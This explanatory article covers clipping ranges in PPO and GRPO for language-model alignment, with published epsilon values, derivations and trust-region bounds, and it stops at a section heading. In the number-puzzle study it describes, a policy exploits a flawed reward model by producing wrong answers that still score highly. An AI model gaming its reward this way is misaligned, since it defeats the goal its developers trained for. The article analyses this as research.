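# Clipping ranges in the alignment of large language models, and the forgetting of general abilities

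## What is clipping, and where does it act when a language model is aligned?

Clipping is part of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO later became the usual algorithm for the last stage of aligning large language models, in which developers train a model to give the kind of answer that people prefer. In each round of PPO, the model writes a batch of answers, and the algorithm then adjusts the model on that batch, usually several times. Clipping discourages large adjustments. Once the probability of a token (a word or a piece of a word) has moved by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction, further movement no longer improves the training objective. This proportion is the clipping range, epsilon (ε).

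Practitioners often recommend a small clipping range ε for alignment, around 0.1 or lower, because they worry that a badly controlled update could erase some of the extensive knowledge a language model already has. Whether a small ε helps prevent this depends on the starting point from which clipping measures changes to the model, and on which changes it discourages.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

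A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it) so that it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The model gains most of its general abilities at this stage, such as factual knowledge, translation, reading comprehension and some programming. It is still a poor assistant, because learning to predict the next token of a web page doesn't train it to follow instructions.

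*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score and is trained on pairs of answers. If the preferred answer scores a and the rejected one scores b, the loss is −log σ(a − b), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as a − b grows.

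In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 different prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or "state". Here the policy is the language model. In the token-level view that Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the state is the text so far, and each new token is an action. The reward fits this view a little awkwardly, because the reward model scores only the finished answer and PPO has to spread that one score over hundreds of tokens.

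PPO uses the advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse a token was than expected. Suppose the model has written "The capital of Australia is", and answers continuing from this point score 0.5 on average. If the model writes "Canberra" next and the expected score rises to 0.9, the advantage of "Canberra" is 0.4. If it writes "Sydney" instead and the expected score drops to 0.1, the advantage is −0.4. The value model, another network that PPO trains alongside the policy, estimates these expected scores. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

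### What training can cost

All of these stages change the same set of weights, so training on something new can damage earlier abilities. When the loss is large, it is called catastrophic forgetting. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a clear example. The team trained a small model on 400 billion tokens of computer code, after which it scored 25.0% on HumanEval, a programming test. They then trained it on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, and its HumanEval score fell to 12.2%, the same as before the code training, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 25.0% to 36.2%. When the team mixed the code and mathematics in a single stage, the model scored 29.3% on HumanEval. All of this was further pretraining, without PPO, so it is an example of catastrophic forgetting but provides little evidence about alignment.

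An alignment tax is the loss of general abilities that comes with alignment training. The term is milder than "catastrophic forgetting", because the loss may be only a few points on a benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues found that their first PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

### Why PPO limits its updates

Generating answers with a large model is slow, so it makes sense to take several optimisation steps on each batch before collecting another. This causes a problem after the first step, because the weights have changed and the model is now learning from answers written by an earlier version of itself. The version that wrote the current batch is called the old policy.

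PPO corrects for the mismatch with the probability ratio:

ratio = (token's probability under the current policy) ÷ (its probability under the old policy)

At the start of each round, the two policies are the same and every ratio is 1. Once the current policy has changed, multiplying each token's advantage by its ratio reweights the old policy's sample to match the current policy, so a token that has become twice as likely counts twice as much. The average of ratio × advantage over the batch estimates how much the current policy has improved on the old one.

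The estimate is reliable only while the new policy stays close to the old one. The advantages measure how well each token worked out when the old policy wrote the rest of the answer, and they are noisy even then. The region around the old policy where the estimate is reliable is called the trust region. Maximizing the estimate does not keep the policy inside this region, because the easiest way to raise ratio × advantage is to keep increasing the ratio of every token with a positive advantage.

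In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained controllers for seven simulated robotics tasks with and without clipping. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result on each task earned 1. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The best clipped version averaged 0.82.

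An earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), dealt with the problem by explicitly limiting the distance between the old policy and the new one. This works, but it requires second-order optimisation, which uses the curvature of the objective and takes a lot of computation for large networks. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a replacement for clipping, explains that clipping approximates the same constraint without that computation.

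### The clipped objective, case by case

For a single token with ratio r and advantage A, PPO maximises

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

and averages this quantity over all the tokens in the batch. The function clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) leaves r alone if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that interval. As for ε, Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists 0.1 and 0.2 as the typical choices.

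If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 and ε is 0.2, the ratio can range from 0.8 to 1.2 before clipping takes effect, so the new policy's probability can range from 0.24 to 0.36. With ε at 0.1, that interval narrows to 0.27–0.33. The table below uses the wider interval, with advantages of +1 and −1.

| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Push on the token |
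|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | up |
| +1 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | up |
| +1 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.21 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | down |
| −1 | 0.39 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | down |

The last column follows from the gradient, the slope of the objective that the optimiser climbs. The gradient is nonzero when the minimum is the unclipped term, which changes with the ratio, and zero when the minimum is the clipped term, which is constant at 0.8 or 1.2 times the advantage.

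The gradient vanishes only when a token has a positive advantage and its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, or a negative advantage and its ratio is below 1 − ε. In the first case, with ε = 0.2, the token's probability has already risen by more than a fifth, and raising it further no longer increases the objective. In the other four combinations of advantage sign and ratio (below, within or above the clipping range), PPO applies the full gradient, without gradually reducing it as the ratio nears the edge of the range.

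The formula needs the minimum because the clip alone would remove the gradient for some tokens whose probabilities have moved the wrong way. In the first row, the token has a positive advantage, yet its probability has fallen to 0.21. This can easily happen because every token depends on the same weights, so a step that helps some tokens also changes the probabilities of others. With the clip alone, the objective for this token would stay at 0.8, and its slope would be zero, so nothing in this term would raise the probability again. The minimum selects 0.7 instead, which restores the slope. In the last row, a token with a negative advantage has risen to 0.39, and the minimum preserves the gradient that lowers it. In both cases the gradient leads back towards the old policy, and PPO never blocks a gradient in that direction. It ignores a change in the ratio only when counting the change would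 improve the objective, which is why Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic estimate of improvement.

Clipping "removes the incentive" to move the token's probability outside 0.24–0.36, as the original paper puts it, but does not confine it to that interval. Lambert makes a stronger and less accurate claim when he writes that clipping ensures the policy "cannot change too drastically in a single update". A token at 0.35 with a positive advantage still gets its full gradient, which may carry it past 0.36, and steps for other tokens may carry it further. Once it is outside, its own term in the objective is flat and does not pull it back.

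How often clipping acts also depends on how many gradient steps the developers take per batch. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts and took one step on each. At the first step every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. From the second step on, clipping can remove a token's contribution to the gradient, but only if the earlier steps, taken on other answers, have already moved its ratio outside the clipping range. The reinforcement-learning run in *DeepSeekMath* took a single step per batch. The ratio is then 1 whenever the algorithm computes a gradient, so in principle the value of ε makes no difference. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, writes out the objective for this one-step case, and the clip disappears from the formula. In practice, some large systems generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so ratios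 can differ from 1 even at the first step.

### GRPO

Much of the later work, especially on models that reason at length before answering, uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO drops the value model, so it doesn't need to train a second large network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

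The clipped part of the objective carries over unchanged, old policy and all. What GRPO does rearrange is a second safeguard, the KL penalty.

### The old policy and the reference model

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over all possible tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, with each token weighted by its probability under the first. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping the two distributions generally changes it. Total variation distance is a simpler measure, the amount of probability that has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the token in the example rises from 0.30 to 0.36 and all other tokens shrink in proportion, the total variation distance is 0.06 and the KL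 divergence from the old distribution to the new one is about 0.008.

Developers who align a language model with PPO commonly add a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the current policy and a reference model, usually a copy saved just before reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used the supervised model from which PPO started as the reference, and subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective, outside the minimum, so it still acts on tokens where clipping has made the minimum's gradient zero.

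Clipping measures the policy's movement from the old policy, while the KL penalty measures its movement from the frozen reference model. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes an alternative to clipping, explains that the reference model anchors training to the initial instruction-tuned model, while the old policy generates the current batch and supplies the denominator of the ratio. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) treats this separation as a defect of standard PPO and tries to correct it.

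The difference matters because the old policy changes every round. Suppose the token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.36 in the first round. The model then writes a new batch, 0.36 becomes the old probability, and the interval for the next round is 0.288–0.432. The reference model still gives the token a probability of 0.30. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers in batches of 512, so it went through 500 old policies but kept the same reference model.

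The reference model sometimes changes during training. In the iterative form of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, an outer loop resets the reference model, and an inner loop resets the old policy with every batch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes a run in which the developers replaced the reference model every 400 steps. They used each batch of 8,192 answers for 16 steps, so the old policy changed 25 times for every change of the reference model.

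The two are easy to confuse. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues also tested an alternative to clipping, a KL penalty that measured distance from the old policy. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents that version, called PPO-penalty, alongside the clipped one. Researchers working on language models kept the name "KL penalty" and the symbol β for its strength, but measured distance from a different model.

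This confusion appears in published work. *ShorterBetter* (2025), on shortening a model's reasoning, and *Think Twice* (2025), on reward models that reason, both write the clipped ratio with the reference model in the denominator. *DeepTool* describes clipping as a guard against excessive deviation from the reference policy. These may well be slips of notation or wording, since GRPO as DeepSeek defined it divides by the old policy, but taken literally they describe a different algorithm. If the ratio compared the current policy with a fixed reference model, an ε of 0.2 would stop rewarding increases in the token's probability beyond 0.36 for the entire run, and a smaller ε would directly limit how far the model could move from its starting point and still be rewarded for moving further. The advice to keep ε small seems to rest on roughly this assumption, but in standard PPO the limit resets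 with every batch.

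## What clipping ranges do language-model projects use?

The most common published value of ε in alignment projects is 0.2. A few projects chose 0.1 or 0.15, and DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with an ε of 10. The advice to keep ε near 0.1 or lower is partly a claim that alignment projects typically do so, and these settings mostly contradict that claim.

### The 2017 comparison

The value 0.2 comes from the original PPO paper. Schulman and colleagues tried three clipping ranges on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0, the average over the 21 runs was 0.76 for an ε of 0.1, 0.82 for 0.2 and 0.70 for 0.3. The best KL penalty they tried instead of clipping scored 0.74.

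These results mildly favor a clipping range of 0.2. The paper reports only three runs per task and no error bars, so the 0.06 difference in score between 0.1 and 0.2 could be partly chance. The difference between the worst clipped version and no clipping is 1.09, so on these tasks, whether the algorithm clipped mattered much more than which range it used.

These controllers also differ greatly from a language model. Each was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and it started untrained. Each batch held 2,048 timesteps of experience, and training went over it ten times in minibatches (small portions of the batch) of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps per batch. InstructGPT took eight. With 320 steps, the policy has many more chances to move far from the old policy, so clipping mattered more for the controllers.

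For Atari video games, the same paper used a smaller range, with ε starting at 0.1 and shrinking steadily to zero during training. This is a published case of "0.1 or lower", though not in alignment. The paper doesn't compare different ranges on Atari, so its results don't show how much the small range helped. The learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, shrank to zero on the same schedule, so the policy would have moved less and less per batch regardless of ε.

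### Projects that use 0.2

OpenAI used a clipping range of 0.2 on language models as early as 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned them from human preferences. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces their code line by line, with the same clipping range and four passes over each batch.

Ouyang and colleagues kept ε at 0.2 for InstructGPT policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all paired with a reward model and a value model of 6 billion parameters each. Besides the eight steps per batch, they used a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a learning rate that stayed constant after a warm-up over the first ten batches. They describe searching over learning rates for the supervised models from which PPO started, but they only state the value of ε.

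More recent alignment experiments also tend to set ε to 0.2. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), which tests reward models that score stretches of text instead of whole answers, uses this value for models up to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it, with four steps on each batch, to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Their reward model was learned from example answers instead of rankings. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same value for five models of 70 to 410 million parameters. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses it in PPO runs with Anthropic's public preference data and an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

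The common use of 0.2 doesn't show that it is the best value, because these projects didn't choose it independently, and many people who use it never tried another. Zeng and colleagues write that they searched very little over such settings and mostly followed standard ones. The small-model experiments used one fixed set of values for every model. The activation-steering experiments ran on a modified version of verl, an open library for reinforcement learning on language models, with an ε of 0.2 and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Both are verl's defaults, according to nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a copy of verl's documentation.

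### Projects that use less than 0.2

The clearest example of a small clipping range in a full-scale alignment project comes from *Baichuan 2* (2023), the report on a family of open models from the Chinese company Baichuan. The company trained chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for 350 iterations of PPO, with an ε of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The report does not explain the choice of 0.1. The KL coefficient started at 0.2, ten times InstructGPT's, and decayed to 0.005.

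Baichuan's developers thus restrained training in several ways at once. They also capped the size of each gradient at 0.5 and trained the value model alone for the first 20 steps, so that the policy would not start learning from untrained estimates. If their chat models kept their general abilities, it would be hard to tell how much the clipping range contributed.

A second case is *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a ByteDance study that trained a small model to combine a few numbers into a target, for example to make 24 out of 2, 3, 4 and 6. It ran PPO with two sources of reward. One was a program that gave 1 for a fully correct answer, 0.1 if only the format was right and 0 otherwise. The other was a trained reward model. The text of the paper gives an ε of 0.15 for all PPO experiments, but the settings listed for the runs with a reward model include an ε of 0.1. One of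 these must be a mistake, but both are below 0.2.

This study is a poor precedent for protecting pretrained knowledge, because the team trained its model from scratch on arithmetic, using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture. Even with a small clipping range, accuracy quickly dropped to zero when the team used the reward model without a penalty for diverging from the supervised model, as the policy found wrong answers that the reward model scored highly.

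Zhang and colleagues then added a safeguard. An answer received a reward of −40 if it contained any token outside the smallest set that together held 95% of the supervised model's probability. Accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, whereas it kept improving with the program's exact reward. The two kinds of run also differed in learning rate and batch size, which could have affected the results, but the paper includes samples of wrong answers with high scores, so the reward model is the likely cause of the decline. A clipping range limits how fast a policy can exploit a mistaken reward but does not correct the reward.

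### DeepSeek-R1's clip ratio of 10

DeepSeek is at the other extreme. The *Nature* version of its R1 report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives a clip ratio of 10 for the first of R1's two reinforcement-learning stages, which is fifty times InstructGPT's value.

The second stage most resembles InstructGPT's training, since its last 400 steps include reward models for helpfulness and safety. Guo and colleagues write that it kept most of the first stage's settings, and the only major change they name is a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model's answers less random. So ε was probably 10 there too. They give no value of ε for R1-Zero, a related model they trained with reinforcement learning alone.

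If R1's ε of 10 applies directly to the clipped objective, its training was very nearly unclipped. An ε of 10 gives a range from −9 to 11. A ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so the lower limit never takes effect, and a token with a negative advantage keeps its gradient however far its probability falls. The upper limit takes effect only when a token with a positive advantage has become more than eleven times as likely. A token that starts with a probability above 1/11, or about 0.09, can't reach that limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches it at 0.11.

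The clip ratio of 10 can also be read another way, because the objective printed in the *Nature* paper compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, an average rise of 0.24% per token brings that product to 11, the upper limit set by a clip ratio of 10. If DeepSeek's code works this way, this limits the average token's rise more tightly than a clip ratio of 0.1 does in ordinary PPO. *DeepSeekMath* gives the same algorithm with a ratio for each token, so the printed formula may be a simplification.

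Guo and colleagues explain their choice of ε, which most projects don't do. They write that a lower value can cut off the gradients of many tokens and so make the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable. They don't connect ε with pretrained knowledge.

### The reported values side by side

The table includes how many gradient steps each project took on a batch before replacing the old policy. "Per pass" means the number of steps in one pass over the batch.

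| Project | ε | Steps per batch | Learning rate | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot control, Schulman and colleagues | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 (0.2 scored best) | 320 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | simulator |
| Atari games, Schulman and colleagues | 0.1, falling to 0 | 12 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 | game score |
| OpenAI's 2019 code, Hugging Face | 0.2 | 4 | falling to 0 | reward model |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 0.2 | 8 | constant after warm-up | reward model |
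| *Baichuan 2* | 0.1 | – | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | reward model |
| Number puzzle, Zhang and colleagues | 0.15 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | exact check |
| Number puzzle, Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 or 0.15 | 88 per pass | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | reward model |
| *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* | 0.2 | – | – | reward model |
| Summaries, Zeng and colleagues | 0.2 | 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | reward model |
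| DeepSeek-R1, first stage, Guo and colleagues | 10 | 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | rules for accuracy, format and language |
| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* | 0.2 | 8 per pass | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | reward model |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | 0.2 | – | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | reward model |

The projects show no sign of a common policy of using a small ε to protect what a model already knows when the KL penalty is weak. The number puzzle fits that pattern, with no KL penalty and a range below 0.2. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't, since its KL coefficient was only 0.001 and its ε was not small. Baichuan combined the smallest ε of any chat model in the table with a KL penalty that began strong. These comparisons are rough, because KL coefficients depend on the scale of the reward.

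### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Two projects with the same ε can let their models change by very different amounts. In the one-step case described earlier, ε has no effect. With 4 or 8 small steps, clipping can have an effect, but may rarely do so.

When Hugging Face engineers ran OpenAI's original 2019 code, clipping affected about 0.5% of tokens after two passes over the data. The probability ratios had a variance of about 0.0008. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its average, so more than 90% of the ratios must have been between 0.9 and 1.1. Halving ε from 0.2 to 0.1 would therefore have left the great majority of tokens unclipped, at least at this early point in training.

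The engineers then switched to a different implementation of Adam, the standard optimiser, and left ε at 0.2. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of recent gradients plus a small constant, which keeps the step from becoming huge when the gradients are tiny. This constant has less influence early in training in the software library PyTorch than in OpenAI's original software, so the first steps are larger in PyTorch. Few papers mention this detail. After the switch, the share of clipped tokens rose to 2.0%, and the KL divergence from the old policy became about six times as large. The most extreme ratios went from 0.74 and 1.23 to 0.40 and 1.81, far outside the nominal range of 0.8 to 1.2.

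The objective also varies. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has separate lower and upper ranges, so no single number describes its clipping. Some methods clip whole answers, as DeepSeek's printed formula does. The verl library offers an extra limit called dual-clip, with a default of 3. It removes the gradient of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio exceeds 3, where ordinary PPO would keep the gradient and might take a very large step. With ε at 0.2, a run with this limit is clipped more tightly than an ordinary run.

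"Clip" is the name of several different settings, so it is easy to pick up the wrong value when collecting them from configuration files. Many projects also clip the value model, so that its predictions can't move too far from the earlier ones in a single round. Zhang and colleagues set this value clip to 10, and *Segmenting Text* reports value clips of 0.2 and 0.25, alongside a policy clip of 0.2. Gradient clipping, like Baichuan's limit of 0.5, caps the overall length of the step and doesn't involve probability ratios.

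### Where the small-range advice comes from

The reasoning behind the advice is easy to find in print, but the number is not. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* attributes PPO's success in alignment to constraints that "prevent the model from deviating destructively from its pre-trained knowledge", and describes the clipped objective as the mechanism that enforces stability. It lists both 0.1 and 0.2 as typical, but offers no experiment in which 0.1 preserves more knowledge. Schulman and colleagues used 0.1 for Atari games and 0.2 for robot control, and the survey may well have taken its values from there.

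Other guidance instead warns against small clipping ranges. Roitman's (2026) textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives 0.2 as the typical range and warns that a model may not learn at all if the range is too small. It attributes catastrophic forgetting to too high a learning rate. DeepSeek's warning about lost gradients is also a reason to avoid small values.

Of the nine language-model projects in the table, six used 0.2, two used something between 0.1 and 0.15, and one used 10. None went below 0.1, so "typically 0.1 or lower" is wrong as a description of published practice. These nine are not a random sample, and companies that keep their settings secret may use other values. For PPO with a reward model, "0.1 or 0.2, more commonly 0.2" would be a fair summary. The closest these works come to supporting a recommendation of 0.1 is Baichuan's use of it, but Baichuan published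 no comparison with 0.2.

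## Why might a language model need a smaller range than a game-playing agent?

The arguments for a small clipping range are general ones, based on real differences between a language model and a game-playing agent. A language model has abilities it could lose, writes long answers, and is usually rewarded with a single score from another imperfect model. The length of the answers is the best reason to limit each update, but the theory behind this reason would require a range far below 0.1. Some of the other arguments concern a distance that clipping doesn't measure.

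### What a pretrained model has to lose

A game-playing agent usually starts with random weights, so a bad early update has little to damage. A language model begins reinforcement learning with nearly everything it learned in pretraining, and a bad update could make it worse at French or programming.

By halfway through training, a game-playing agent also has skills to lose, and Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that one unrestrained step can make a policy's performance collapse. A better argument for a smaller range is that a language model may not recover the abilities it loses. An agent that forgets how to jump over a gap soon scores badly, and it relearns because the reward favors jumping. An alignment reward may never test French, so a model that loses some of its French gets no signal to restore it.

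The risk of forgetting general abilities is a good reason to limit how far a language model moves from its starting point over the whole run. It is a weaker reason for a small ε, because clipping measures movement from the old policy, which changes with every batch. The original PPO settings also don't support the idea that language models need a smaller range than game-playing agents, since Schulman and colleagues gave their Atari agents a smaller range than most language-model projects use.

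Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) claim instead, in *Back to Basics*, that starting from a pretrained model makes destructive updates less likely. After the first token of an answer, their fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They expect its gradients to be less noisy than an untrained policy's because it has so few realistic choices at each step. When they trained models of about 7 billion parameters on human preferences, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Turning clipping off either raised the reward slightly or made no difference.

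Their settings probably explain part of this result. They used a low learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and only two gradient steps per batch, so clipping could affect only the second step. Unclipped training can evidently be stable under these settings. But they measured only reward, preference, fluency and diversity, so we can't tell from these experiments whether it preserves the model's knowledge or other general abilities.

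### Small changes multiply over a long answer

An answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound quickly. If each of 100 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 7 times as likely (1.02¹⁰⁰). If all 100 ratios are at the upper edge of the clipping range, the answer becomes about 14,000 times as likely with an ε of 0.1, and about 83 million times with an ε of 0.2.

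These figures assume that all the ratios move in the same direction. If 50 tokens become 2% likelier and the other 50 become 2% less likely, the whole answer becomes only about 2% less likely. Still, the ratios could plausibly move together, especially in GRPO, where every token in an answer has the same advantage.

Ratios multiply over the tokens of an answer, which is a problem because PPO's estimate of improvement ignores this. PPO weights each token's advantage by that token's ratio alone, but the current policy may also be more or less likely than the old one to reach that point in the answer. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact weight is the product of all the ratios up to and including the token's own. If the first 50 ratios are all 1.02, the exact weight for the 50th token is about 2.7, but PPO uses 1.02.

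Using the product would correct the error but add a lot of noise, since a few answers with very large ratios could dominate the average. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the ratio for a single token, which is biased but has low variance, and the ratio for a whole answer, which is unbiased but has high variance.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a compromise from Alibaba's Qwen team, takes the geometric mean of an answer's ratios and clips the answer as a whole. Its lower and upper ranges are 0.0003 and 0.0004. Because these limits apply to an average over the entire answer, they aren't comparable with the usual ε, which is hundreds of times larger. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a geometric mean of 1.0004 makes the whole answer about 1.5 times as likely.

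The team compared this method, GSPO, with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens, yet it scored better in mathematics and programming with the same amount of computation. This supports limiting the change in whole answers, but not a smaller range for single tokens, because the team carefully tuned GRPO's ranges for the comparison and settled on 0.2 and 0.27. Developers still disagree about whether to clip single tokens or whole answers. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip single tokens, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO.

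### The trust-region bound

Trust-region theory puts the length argument into a formula. For answers of up to T tokens, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

The true improvement is the change in average reward when the new policy replaces the old one. The estimated improvement uses only answers from the old policy. It is the average, over those answers, of the reward multiplied by the sum of (ratio − 1) over all the answer's tokens. ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the largest absolute value of the reward an answer can get. D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions over every text that the model might be continuing, so a big change in the distribution after just one text is enough to make D large.

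The last term, the penalty, covers the error from ignoring the multiplication. For each token, this error depends on two changes multiplied together:

1. The first is the change in the token's own probability. On average over the old policy's answers, its ratio differs from 1 by at most 2D.
2. The second is the change in everything that follows the token. The ratio for the rest of the answer differs from 1 by at most 2D, on average, for each remaining token. After token t there are T − t of these, so the total is at most 2(T − t)D.
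3. Multiplying the two changes by the largest reward gives an error of at most 4ξ(T − t)D² for token t.
4. Adding up T − t from the first token to the last gives T(T − 1)/2, so the total error is at most 2ξT(T − 1)D².

The penalty grows roughly with the square of the answer's length because a change at any token can combine with a change at any later token. The penalty is zero for a one-token answer because there are no later tokens.

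Qi and colleagues connect D to ε through the total variation distance, which is half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. If every ratio differs from 1 by exactly ε, then D is ε/2. For answers of 100 tokens and a largest reward of 1, the penalty is 2 × 100 × 99 × D², or 19,800 × D². Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore reduces D from 0.1 to 0.05 and the penalty from 198 to 49.5.

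Neither penalty leaves a useful guarantee. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no update could lower the average reward by more than 2 anyway. A large estimated improvement can't offset the penalty, because with 100 tokens and an ε of 0.1 the estimate is at most 10. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.0045.

| Tokens in the answer | Penalty at ε = 0.2 | Penalty at ε = 0.1 | ε for a penalty of 0.1 |
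|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | any |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 198 | 49.5 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 19,980 | 4,995 | 0.00045 |

The theory therefore supports smaller steps for longer answers, roughly in inverse proportion to their length, but it doesn't justify setting ε to either 0.1 or 0.2. Halving ε cuts the penalty to a quarter, but this makes little practical difference because the penalty is still 49.5.

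The same theory can be applied to game-playing agents, whose developers usually discount future rewards, for example by making each reward count 1% less for every step of delay. With that discount, the penalty in the older version of the bound is 2 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01², or 19,800, times ξD², where ξ is now the largest advantage instead of the largest reward. An answer of 100 tokens has the same coefficient. By this measure, a language model that writes 100 tokens needs no smaller range than such an agent, and one that writes 1,000 tokens needs a range about a tenth as large.

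*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the classical bound acceptable for control tasks of about 100 steps but useless for long answers. It assumes, as an example, a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. Li, Wu and colleagues show that keeping every ratio within ε of 1 limits this divergence to about ε²/2, so the example corresponds to an ε of about 0.014. The penalty in the bound is then about 1 for 100 steps but 1,677 for 4,096 tokens, even though the reward is at most 1.

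Tighter bounds help, but not enough. The best one that Li, Liu and colleagues derive reduces 1,677 to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variation distances are also known to be small. Another bound uses the fact that total variation distance cannot exceed 1. In the 100-token example, it lowers the penalty from 198 to 37.8 at an ε of 0.2, and from 49.5 to 17.9 at 0.1. The limit of 1 has no effect for very small steps, so a penalty of 0.1 still requires an ε of about 0.0045.

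An update can have a large penalty and still be harmless, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the errors at all the tokens add up in the same direction. Real training seems to be much milder. When Hugging Face ran OpenAI's 2019 code, the variance of the ratios was about 0.0008, which puts the average total variation distance at 0.014 or less. Using 0.014 for D in the 100-token formula gives a penalty of about 4, even though hardly any of those ratios came near the edge of a 0.2 range. However, clipping doesn't confine the ratios to the range, so D can be larger than ε/2.

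### A reward model far from its training text

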